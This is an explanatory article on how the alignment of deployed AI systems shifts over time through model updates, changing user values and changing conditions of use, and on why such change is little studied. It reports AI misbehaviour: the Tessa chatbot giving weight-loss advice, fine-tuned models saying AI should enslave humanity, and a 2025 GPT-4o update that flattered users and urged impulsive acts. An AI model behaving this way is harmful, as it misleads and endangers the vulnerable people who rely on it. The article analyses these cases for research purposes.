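# How the alignment of deployed AI systems changes over time, and why it is little studied

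## What it means for alignment to change over time

AI alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Developers and researchers mostly check this match around the time a system is released. A system that was well aligned then can be poorly aligned a year later because its developer has updated it, its users want something different, or they ask it questions that nobody tested it on.

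Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to people worried about eating disorders, went through such a change. The version that researchers tested could give only a limited number of prewritten replies, according to the public radio station WYSU (2023). The survey study *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* notes that randomised trials found Tessa worked under controlled conditions. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, made a "systems upgrade" that let it compose new replies with generative AI. In 2023 Tessa gave people advice on dieting and weight loss, and NEDA took it down days after the press reported this (Wells, 2023, *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it gave weight loss advice*). NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told the charity about the change, but the founder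 of Cass said that the contract covered it.

Tessa was not perfectly aligned at release. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that it was ever purely rule-based, and describes a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, to which the chatbot replied cheerfully about her great qualities. Still, Tessa's alignment clearly got worse, and it did so because the system changed. Michigan Public (2023) reported that weight-loss advice was against NEDA's policy, and nobody claims that the policy had changed.

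### Where an assistant's behaviour comes from

Most current assistants run on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The developer first trains the model to predict text. In a later stage called post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions, refuses some requests and adopts a certain manner. Most work on alignment happens during post-training.

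A common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model is trained to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that this feedback dates from when it was collected and does not update by itself once people are using the model. Developers also train models towards behaviour described in written documents. OpenAI, for example, publishes a long description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which it calls "a target for where we want model behavior to go".

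A model version is one set of weights that a developer puts into use. A product name can cover several versions over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that changed the style of its answers. The name stayed the same, so someone who used the product in early May and again in June was using two different systems.

A model's behaviour can also vary while its weights stay fixed, because it responds to whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time. This includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Many assistants also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, often have a memory too. Tomašev and colleagues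 note that an agent with accumulated memories can adjust its picture of the user indefinitely.

### Alignment as a relation

Alignment is a relation between a system and a target under given conditions of use. A system can therefore stop being aligned without changing, if the target or the conditions change, just as a mother can stop being taller than her son because he has grown.

The alignment target is whatever the system is supposed to match, which may be one person's preferences, a group's values, or a developer's written specification. The alignment gap is the measured disagreement between the system's behaviour and that target at a given time. It can be written as G(S, T, C), where S is the system, T is the target and C is the conditions. A change in any of the three can change G. Tomašev and colleagues use a special case. They represent a user's values as a list of numbers V and the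 assistant's model of those values as another list M, both indexed by time, and define the gap as the distance between them, ‖V − M‖.

A claim that alignment has improved or worsened needs to specify the target, because the same change can be an improvement against one target and a decline against another. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although it acknowledged that some subscribers had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day, and that its defenders found the newer GPT-5.2 a worse fit, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails against the kind of attachment they had formed. Those guardrails bring the model closer to what OpenAI wants but move it further from what these users want.

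A change in conditions can change a system's alignment even when the system and the target stay the same. Suppose an assistant gives bad answers to 5% of everyday questions and 40% of questions from people in a crisis. If crisis questions make up 1% of traffic, the overall rate of bad answers is 5.35%. If word spreads that the assistant is comforting to talk to at night, and crisis questions rise to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 8.5%, even though the weights and the standard for a good answer haven't changed.

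A snapshot evaluation tests alignment at one moment, against a target that the evaluators have also measured once, and yields a single value of G. Two snapshots a year apart yield two values, and the difference between them combines the effects of everything that may have changed during that year.

### Long-term is not the same as dynamic

Writers on alignment often use "long-term" and "dynamic" together, though a long-term question is one with a distant horizon and a dynamic question is one about a relation that changes. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives an example that is long-term without being dynamic. An assistant books restaurants for five friends who eat together often and like different food. Somebody is disappointed on any one evening, but over fifty evenings the assistant can treat everyone fairly. One can score its fairness at the end,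 after every ten restaurants, or every night, and the scores will differ a good deal even though the friends' tastes and the assistant's way of choosing stay the same.

Tessa is the opposite case, since a single upgrade was enough to change the relation, without a long horizon. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives a third example, in which a person's values only appear to change. A manager tells an employee who values transparency to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. Tzeng and Dignum would call this a short-term compromise, after which people tend to return to their values. An assistant that observed the employee only during the negotiations might wrongly conclude that the employee had stopped caring about transparency.

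### Drift, value change and two near neighbours

Drift refers only to gradual changes in a system's behaviour that nobody intended. Tessa's upgrade was not drift, because the change was sudden and Cass made it on purpose, even if nobody wanted the advice that followed. It would be drift if an agent's stored notes gradually shifted its answers over months in a direction that neither the user nor the developer chose.

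Value change is a real change in what a person or a society holds important. It differs from response instability, where someone answers the same question differently at different times for whatever reason, perhaps only inattention. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that alignment methods commonly treat judgments from a single session as a stable target.

How fast the target of alignment changes depends on which part of a person it consists of. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values, and collects evidence that all of these change, at very different rates. Hunger alters what people choose within hours. Priorities shift with age towards close relationships and emotional balance, and societies' values change as generations replace one another. An assistant's picture of its user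 can therefore be out of date within hours if it tracks clicks, but may stay accurate for years if it tracks the user's deepest commitments. Only the slow changes are value change in the strict sense, though any of these changes can open a gap between the system and its target.

Machine learning has an older term, concept drift, for changes in the data rather than in the system. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines it as an unforeseeable change over time in the process that generates the data. For a spam filter, the data are emails and their correct labels. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates "real" drift, in which the correct label for a given input changes, from "virtual" drift, in which the mix of inputs changes. In the terms above, real concept drift is a change in the target, and virtual concept drift is a change in the conditions of use. A paper can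 therefore report severe concept drift when the model has not changed, which is nearly the opposite of what drift means for an AI assistant.

Ordinary loss of accuracy is a separate case. An assistant that quotes last year's tax threshold is wrong, but its user still wants the same thing, the current threshold. If the test cases include questions of fact, outdated answers alone will increase the measured gap. Testers can check for this by putting the current threshold into the context window and asking again. If the answer is now correct, the model lacked information, but if the user would still reject it, the problem has another cause.

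### Comparing old and new systems with old and new targets

Suppose a developer keeps 100 fixed test cases, each with several possible answers. At release, the system disagrees with the target on 10 of them. A year later, a new version disagrees with that year's target on 18. The obvious explanation for the increase is that the new version is worse.

Two more measurements put that reading to the test. The developer runs the old system against the new target and finds 15 disagreements, then runs the new system against the old target and finds 12. Because the 100 cases are the same throughout, the conditions of use play no part. The rise of 8 now splits as follows:

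- The change of target alone accounts for 15 − 10 = 5.
- The change of system alone accounts for 12 − 10 = 2.
- The remaining 18 − 10 − 5 − 2 = 1 is an interaction, which appears only because both changed.

It helps to see how individual cases could produce these numbers. On five cases the system used to agree with the target, and the target then moved away. On three others the update broke an answer that had been right. On one more case the old system was wrong, and the update brought it round to the answer that the target used to contain; in the meantime the target had moved on to a third answer. By the old standard the update broke three cases and repaired one, a net loss of 2. By the new standard the repair counts for nothing. That wasted repair is the interaction. (Nine further cases were wrong all along.)

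An analyst can add the leftover 1 to one of the other parts, but the choice is arbitrary. If the analyst counts the change in the target first, the system's share is 18 − 15 = 3. If the analyst counts the change in the system first, the system's share is 2 and the target's grows to 6. Reporting the interaction separately avoids treating either order as the correct one.

The snapshots alone, 10 and 18, are compatible with quite different histories:

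| History | Old system, old target | Old system, new target | New system, old target | New system, new target | Due to target | Due to system | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 10 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the system changed | 10 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the target changed | 10 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The practical advice differs by row. Going back to the old version removes the whole rise if only the system changed, and none of it if only the target changed. In the worked example, it lowers the count from 18 to 15, which leaves most of the problem in place. The developer needs the middle columns to know which row applies, however precise the two snapshots are. Filling in those columns requires that someone kept a working copy of the old system and a usable record of the old target.

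The target of alignment can be harder to preserve than the system itself. A developer can store a model's weights and run them again years later. A written specification can also be stored, although a fair comparison needs the old test questions and marking rules too. Researchers can study people's past preferences only if somebody asked about them at the time.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides half of the scores in the table. It reports how often several OpenAI models complied with the current Model Spec on 596 short prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking grading all the answers, including its own. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and the later GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, so the gap fell from 28% to 11%. Guo and Wolfe say that some increase was to be expected, since the Spec had changed after the older models were trained, but that the results also reflect real improvement.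 Because both scores use the newer Spec, they can't show how much of the increase came from each. That would also require scoring both models against the Spec from GPT-4o's time.

A similar difficulty affects OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Clinicians reviewed 507 responses in conversations that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot, and found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. At the same time, OpenAI was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It had also rewritten parts of the Model Spec, which it said made longstanding goals "more explicit", though the changes could be seen as either a new target or a clearer statement of the old one. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing.

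### Two hard cases

The first case is a system that stays the same while its users change. Tzeng and Dignum imagine a society that grows more concerned about environmental sustainability, so that people want advice that gives it more weight. An assistant from before the shift still answers as it did. By the definitions above it has not drifted, and a test that compares its answers with its earlier ones will find no change. But the gap between the assistant and its users has grown, from 10 to 15 in the worked example. If the target is instead a written specification that nobody has revised, the gap is still 10. Calling the unchanged system misaligned with its users means only that the two no longer match. It does not blame the system for what people did, though some readers may take it that way, and it leaves open which of the two ought to change.

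The model of Tomašev and colleagues shows how updating limits the gap between a user's values and the assistant's picture of them. Suppose the user's values move a fixed distance v at every step. If the assistant never updates its picture, the gap grows by v each time, without limit. If it closes a fraction λ of the gap at each step, the gap settles at v/λ, where the two movements balance, and does not reach zero while the user's values keep moving. With λ at 0.1, the paper's default, the assistant trails the user by ten steps' worth of change.

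The second case is more troublesome. The system and its users change together, so the gap is zero at the start and at the end, and alignment looks perfect whenever it is measured. Yet the users' preferences may have changed a great deal, and the system may have caused that change. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue for asking both whether a system satisfies people's preferences and how it affects the way those preferences develop.

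The blind spot can be calculated in the same mathematical model, where the user is pulled towards a changing environment with strength w and towards the assistant's slightly outdated picture of the user with strength α. Once the motion is steady, the user trails the environment by v(α + λ)/(λw), while the gap between user and assistant is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. With the paper's defaults (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), the user trails the environment by 20 steps' worth of change without the assistant's influence and by 40 with it, but the gap is 10 in both cases. The model also makes people's use of the assistant depend only on this gap, so they have no cue to stop, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. These results come from equations, and nobody has observed them in a population. The model also assumes that people's values ought to follow the environment. The paper lists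 this as a limitation, since a society can also move towards something worse.

The four-way comparison detects the second case if someone has kept the old system and the old target. Suppose the old system disagrees with the new target on 20 cases out of 100, and the new system disagrees with the old target on 20. The target's change then contributes 20, the system's change 20, and the interaction −40, for a total of zero. The gap is the same as before because two large changes cancel out. We cannot tell from these numbers whether the system followed the people, the people followed the system, or both responded to the news. Whether a match reached by changing people is acceptable is a moral question, which measuring disagreement cannot settle.

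## Why reviews of alignment research say little about time

Three literature reviews from 2024 to 2026 discuss how the alignment gap changes over time, and all treat the subject as important, but none counts the studies that have measured the gap more than once.

### What the reviewers read and what they found

For *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues collected 34,213 papers published from January 2019 to January 2024, nearly all from the main conferences on machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,136, and a closer look narrowed them to 411. Two people then independently recorded which of the review's topics each paper dealt with, and their records agreed with a probability of 0.78.

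A paper qualified if it could help answer at least one of six questions: which human values researchers have tried to align systems with, how to quantify values, how to build them into systems, how to help people understand and evaluate alignment, how to design interfaces for working with AI, and how to adapt AI to different groups. None of the questions or search keywords concerns time. The closest topic in the coding scheme is "Behavioral Data Analytics", which covers collecting large-scale and "potentially longitudinal" data on how groups behave.

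Shen and colleagues nevertheless concluded that current research largely overlooks long-term change, that the literature often treats alignment as static, and that the joint evolution of people and AI is one of three main challenges for the future. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a later paper for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, again reports significant gaps in long-term interaction design. It draws on the same team's review of over 400 papers, so it adds little independent evidence.

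For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for computer science papers in English up to November 2023 and found 734. They screened these down to 128, then added 44 from the reference lists of those papers. One person coded the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then the full text of 85. The reviewers built their categories from what they read rather than from a list set in advance, so time could become a category without anyone looking for it.

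It turned up as "value dynamism", their name for changes in the values that matter to a system and in how people rank them. McKinlay and colleagues describe three speeds:

- Context can change between one decision and the next. A care robot may need to act on different values with a patient and with the patient's family, and it may have only the time it takes to cross from one room to another.
- Stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system, change more slowly. Someone who used social media for entertainment may decide to protect their mental health instead, and a recommender that used to suit them no longer does.
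- Society changes over years, decades or centuries. Duelling was once a proper answer to an insult and is now illegal in many countries, although people still understand what honour is.

In the previous section's terms, the first is a change in the conditions of use and the other two are changes in the target. McKinlay and colleagues support these time frames with examples and arguments but give no measured rates. They say it is unclear how often anyone should check a system's picture of its stakeholders.

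The newest of the three reviews, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), discusses time more than the other two do. It organises alignment research using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It identifies three challenges: people's preferences differ, objectives at different levels conflict, and everything changes over time. It describes the third more as "a temporal extension" of the first two than as a category of its own.

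Cai and colleagues also describe a formal model of changing values, taken from a 2024 project called ProgressGym. The model treats people's values as a hidden state that the system can infer only from indirect evidence. A transition rule determines how those values change, and a utility function scores the whole history of states and actions instead of one answer at a time. This formulation is sensible, but to use it, researchers must either measure how real people's values change or assume a transition rule. Most of the other work the review cites on this challenge consists of training methods and simulations. In one study, social norms evolve among artificial agents through a process modelled on genetic selection. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that theory is less mature for long-term evolution than for learning preferences.

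### "Neglected" is a judgement

Shen and colleagues counted the papers on each of their topics, but study length was not one of them. McKinlay and colleagues charted papers by year and type, which shows when researchers published but not how long they observed anything. Cai and colleagues don't report a count of longitudinal studies either. So when reviewers call change over time neglected, they are reporting an impression. It deserves some weight because they have read hundreds of papers, but we can't tell from it whether the share of longitudinal studies is 1% or 10%, or whether it is rising.

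Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) come closer to an estimate in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*. They write that most studies of people using AI last hours or weeks, while real use develops over months or years, and cite a World Bank trial of generative AI in education that measured learning after six weeks. They base the claim on their own reading and a workshop with 13 experts from universities, regulators, civil society and the private sector. They note that the participants rarely disagreed, possibly because most worked on AI safety or critical theory and few built AI tools. Such a group would probably have accepted the claim without a count of the studies.

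McKinlay and colleagues found only two papers in which people examined or worked with a system in a way that assessed its alignment. One compared people's goals with the reward function that a system was pursuing. The other put people in teams with robots that could override their preferences. Any study that tracked people's assessments of a system over time would have to be one of these two, so the corpus contains at most two such studies. Most evaluations in the corpus were simulations or theoretical proofs, which suggests that the field seldom has people assess alignment at all, and so will hardly ever have them do it repeatedly.

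A proper count would not be difficult. For each paper, a reviewer would record how long the researchers followed the same system or people, and what they measured each time. It would help to report the result as a share of the papers that measure something, since much of this literature is theory. HCI researchers have done something similar for their own field. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) cites a review of longitudinal studies published at CHI, the main HCI conference, between 1982 and 2019.

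### Possible reasons for the gap

There are two things to explain. Reviewers did not count long studies, and they also found few to discuss.

One explanation is that reviews sort papers by method. In the scheme of Shen and colleagues, a ten-minute study and a three-year study would fall in the same category if both asked people to rate answers. This explains very well why reviews don't count studies by length, but it does much less to explain why the studies themselves are missing, because McKinlay and colleagues did not start from a fixed scheme and still found almost no measurement with people.

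The underlying research may also be built around feedback that people give only once. That would fit the standard training methods, which use a stored set of past comparisons. McKinlay and colleagues add that researchers usually try to align two agents with each other, at least one of which typically behaves in a fixed way. Such studies can't show what happens when both agents change. But none of the reviewers counted how many studies collect feedback only once. Some methods collect it continuously while a system is running, and Shen and colleagues have a category for those. Even continuous feedback may come from different people over time.

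Neither review could have included a published year-long study of ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public only on 30 November 2022. Researchers who recruited people that day and followed them for a year would have finished collecting data on the last day that McKinlay and colleagues' search covered, and two months before the end of the period that Shen and colleagues covered. They would still have had to analyse the data and get through peer review. The dates don't explain the lack of such studies for older technology, since recommender systems had been in wide use for many years by then, and voice assistants for several. They also explain less with each year that passes, and in August 2026 Cai and colleagues were still relying largely on methods and simulations.

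Long studies are also difficult because developers often replace models before researchers can finish. Pi and colleagues describe frequent updates as a moving target that can make a study impossible to replicate. GPT-4o, for example, was in ChatGPT for less than two years. Researchers who want to know the effect of one particular system therefore have good reason to keep their studies short. But those who study how alignment changes can treat the replacement of models as part of their subject and record each update. Researchers can also run a model with public weights for as long as they like. Frequent replacement therefore helps explain why cautious researchers avoid long studies, but it doesn't show that such studies are impossible. Researchers also have limited access to data, since companies hold most of the records of how people use their products.

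The last usual explanation is that the work exists under other names. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes longitudinal research on people and AI as an active area that psychology, HCI and the behavioural sciences lead, and that NLP so far does not. The reviews were unlikely to find this work. McKinlay and colleagues kept only papers that Scopus classed as computer science, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that psychology and cognitive science lay mostly outside their scope. Shen and colleagues also excluded voice assistants, wearable devices and physical robots, which are the kinds of AI that people live with. They would therefore have excluded a study like the one *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* cites on a real-world deployment of voice assistants among older adults.

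This explanation has the best evidence behind it, because the reviewers describe the limits of their scope in their own methods, but it doesn't show that alignment over time has been well studied elsewhere. Controlled studies in this area often test whether certain kinds of AI output make people report feeling better or worse. These results are useful, but a person can feel better while the assistant moves further from what they want. Measuring the alignment gap requires measuring both what the assistant does and what the person wants.

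Shen and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that alignment researchers tend to use "the long term" to mean artificial general intelligence, a future system that would match or exceed human abilities. About a quarter of the papers in McKinlay and colleagues' first round of coding cited Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence. So a researcher interested in the future could work on a famous problem without following today's users for two years. The citations show that the problem was influential, but not that it drew anyone away from other work.

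### The argument that time needs study of its own

The reviewers' case for studying change over time is spread across many pages and is rarely set out in order. It can be put like this:

1. Alignment is a relation between a system, a target and the conditions of use.
2. At least one of these changes while people are using the system.
3. A test at release does not reveal how far they will change, or in which direction.
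4. Some of the changes result from earlier use, and separate tests cannot show this.
5. Therefore, researchers need to follow the same systems and the same people over time.

The first premise is a definition, and one could instead define alignment as a property of the system alone, for example as compliance with a document that never changes. The argument would then no longer cover changes in the target, but it would still cover changes in the system and the conditions.

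The evidence for the second premise is stronger for systems than for people. Developers' release notes show that systems change. As evidence that people change, the reviewers rely mainly on general considerations and on examples like duelling, which took far longer to fall out of favour than any AI product has existed. If the relevant values move only over decades, a developer could reasonably ignore them during the life of a product. The premise needs faster changes, like that of the social media user who wants something else this year. Whether such changes are common is an empirical question that the reviews leave open.

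The third premise would fail if change were predictable. Shen and colleagues propose forecasting how human values will develop and preparing AI systems in advance. With a forecasting method that worked, a developer could test a new model today against the values expected next year. But checking whether the method works requires comparing its forecasts with what people turn out to value, and that takes measurements over time. Forecasting could reduce the need for long studies later, but it can't replace the first ones.

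Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Without it, the argument supports only the conclusion that developers should retest from time to time.

### Are repeated snapshots enough?

A sceptic could accept the first three premises and propose a simpler remedy. Developers would test every release before it goes out, using current questions and asking a fresh sample of people what they want. They would release the model if the gap between its behaviour and what people want is small, and fix it first if the gap is large. On this view, they would not need to know what caused the gap.

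This is a good objection, because re-testing is easier than following people for years, and nobody drops out halfway. It suits a field in which models change every few months, since each test concerns the model that is about to be used. Polling organisations also learn a great deal about public opinion from new samples each time. Re-testing fits existing practice too, as the usual frameworks for assessing AI risk rely on evaluation before release or on a regular schedule, according to Pi and colleagues.

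The objection is right for some questions. Testing the new version is enough to show whether it complies with a written specification. Re-testing might also have been enough for Tessa, since a few conversations about dieting after the upgrade could well have exposed the problem. But according to the charity, Cass never mentioned the upgrade, and testers can test every release only if they know about each one.

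The trouble begins when the people being asked are different people each time. Suppose an assistant has 100 users in January, of whom 60 say it does what they want. In December it again has 100 users, and now 80 say so. The developer has changed nothing. Here are two ways this could have happened:

| | Satisfied in January | What happened during the year | Satisfied in December |
|---|---|---|---|
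| Users were replaced | 60 of 100 | 25 dissatisfied users left; 25 people joined, of whom 20 were satisfied | 80 of 100 |
| Users changed | 60 of 100 | The same 100 people stayed, and 20 of them went from dissatisfied to satisfied | 80 of 100 |

In the first history, the assistant failed 25 people, who left, and nobody's preferences changed. In the second, 20 people came to accept an assistant that had not changed, perhaps because they learned to use it better or lowered their standards. Both histories produce the same two snapshots, so larger samples would not help. Following the original 100 people, including those who leave, would distinguish the two histories.

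It would not tell us why the 20 people changed. Their friends or the news might have persuaded them. To find out whether the assistant was responsible, researchers also need a comparison group, ideally similar people assigned at random to use it less or not at all. The fourth premise is therefore easy to overstate. Separate snapshots can't identify the cause of a change in people, and following the same people can't either without a suitable comparison group.

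Effects that build up are a second problem for the sceptic. Pi and colleagues argue that the risks of assistants that people use for long periods mostly emerge gradually, while the usual evaluations look at fixed points in time. Repeated tests can miss a small effect of this kind. Suppose a new user has a 50% chance of checking an assistant's next answer against another source, and each conversation lowers that chance by 1% of its current value. The chance is 49.5% after one conversation and about 18% after 100.

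Suppose a tester compares people who have just had one conversation with people who have had none, and observes each person once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point at the 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly 157,000 people in each group. Comparing people after 100 conversations with people who have had none would take only about 30 in each. The developer could release a dozen versions during those 100 conversations, and each could pass its own test, because the harm builds up across versions.

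A sceptic could fairly suggest comparing people who have already had 100 conversations with new users on a single day, which requires no waiting, but this wouldn't show whether the assistant caused any difference between them. People who keep using an assistant may have been less inclined to check things from the beginning, while careful people may have given up after a week. The comparison would then show a large difference even if the assistant had no effect on anyone. To rule this out, testers need measurements of the experienced users from before they started using the assistant.

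Nobody has shown that real assistants produce effects as large as those in this example. If such effects turn out to be rare or tiny, the sceptic will have been right in practice, and regular testing with good records will mostly be enough. But finding out whether they are rare or tiny requires at least some long studies, because re-testing can't establish it.

### What has received more attention since 2025

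Interest has grown quickly, most visibly in HCI. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* that a 2025 workshop on alignment in both directions between people and AI received more than 100 submissions, and that a related meeting at CHI the same year filled its room. Their proposal for a further workshop in 2026 includes strategies for keeping systems aligned as people and AI change, but these are part of only one of its four goals. Submissions to the earlier workshop could be about any aspect of the subject, so the numbers show more interest in the general area but not how many people are measuring anything over time.

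Methods have advanced too. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to make longitudinal studies easier to run. The group includes researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, Adobe and Apple. *Long-term Measurements* compares controlled trials, field studies and simulated users as sources of data. It also describes a 2026 experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter people or agree with them too readily, in which people interacted with sycophantic AI over three weeks and researchers examined how they saw their relationships. People may use an assistant for years, but three weeks is long enough to look for effects that a single session would miss.

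Theory has also expanded. The mathematical model of Tomašev and colleagues (2026) and the account of changing preferences by Kanwal and Tran (2026) deal directly with targets that change over time. They offer precise hypotheses about people and assistants, and testing these will require data from both over the same period.

Research on maintaining alignment after release seems to have moved more slowly. McKinlay and colleagues found that, up to 2023, researchers had neglected the continuing work of evaluating a system, collecting feedback and correcting it, which they call "value calibration". Cai and colleagues still list a closely related problem as future work in 2026. When a model keeps learning after release, new training can overwrite the behaviour that earlier training instilled. Techniques exist to limit this forgetting, but according to Cai and colleagues, most aim to preserve what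 the model has learned in general, and few prioritise what keeps it aligned.

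## Changes from one model version to the next

Retraining a model to make a new version can similarly overwrite earlier training. The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so training that improves one kind of answer can unintentionally change others.

### How an update changes behaviour that nobody meant to change

New training data can change a model's alignment even when it covers a narrow subject. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes several experiments with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In one, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the examples presented it as serving an educational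 purpose. In another, Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. The effects are sometimes small. When Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning.

Kaplan's own experiments show that a tester could easily miss such a change by testing a model in only one setting. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning switched on, it behaved as if all the advice had been correct until that share reached 90%. Kaplan caused these changes on purpose, so his results don't show how often a developer's ordinary updates have such effects.

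The training method matters as well as the data. In *Value Drifts*, a 2025 study of post-training, preference data that favoured answers opposing abortion raised the share of such answers by 68 percentage points under one training algorithm and by 7 under another. Reward signals, the scores given to a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are another source of change and played a part in the GPT-4o update described below.

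A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares the effect of changing instructions with the effect of changing versions. Successive Claude and Gemini models rated the same scientific papers under different rating instructions and system prompts. These changes moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between old and new versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. When the instructions said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. The sample was only about two dozen papers, but the gap between versions is far too large for the wording of the instructions to explain.

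### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison of versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. OpenAI still offered both versions of each model to programmers at the time.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
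| Telling prime from composite numbers, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (defined by a rule about their digits), correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Code that ran exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Questions that require combining facts, correct | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
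| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles, correct | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the study had found changes in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers had inferred. The coding result supports this. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's score was 70% in June, up from 52% in March.

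Chen and colleagues first tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. The essay tested 500 composite numbers, found that the March GPT-4 almost always said "prime" and the June one almost always said "composite", and concluded that both were guessing. Chen and colleagues later made half of their numbers composite, and the March version still scored 84%, with about 70% of the composites right. The results probably differ because the essay used only products of two primes above 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in a range. Most of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could apparently recognize these easier cases.

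The main thing the June GPT-4 had lost was the habit of writing out its reasoning. Although the prompts asked for step-by-step thinking, its average answer on the prime questions shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for steps, the March version's lead on primes fell from 33 points to 9, and the June version did better on happy numbers, with 32% against 27%. The essay acknowledges that this helps little if people's software relied on the old habit.

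The survey results are more relevant to alignment. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the opinion questions in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions changed. When the same version was asked twice, only 2.8% of answers changed in March and 7.0% in June, so randomness can't explain the difference. Kaplan calls repeating a test on an unchanged model a null test. Without one, a reader cannot tell a small change from noise.

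GPT-4 stopped answering most of the survey questions. That is an improvement if a chatbot should keep its opinions to itself, and a decline if it should give a straight answer to users who want one. Chen and colleagues measured the change but did not measure it against a target. Changes on the sensitive questions are easier to judge, because the researchers chose questions that a model should not answer directly. Zou, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general," whether the models were getting better or worse.

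### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

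Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's fixed tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

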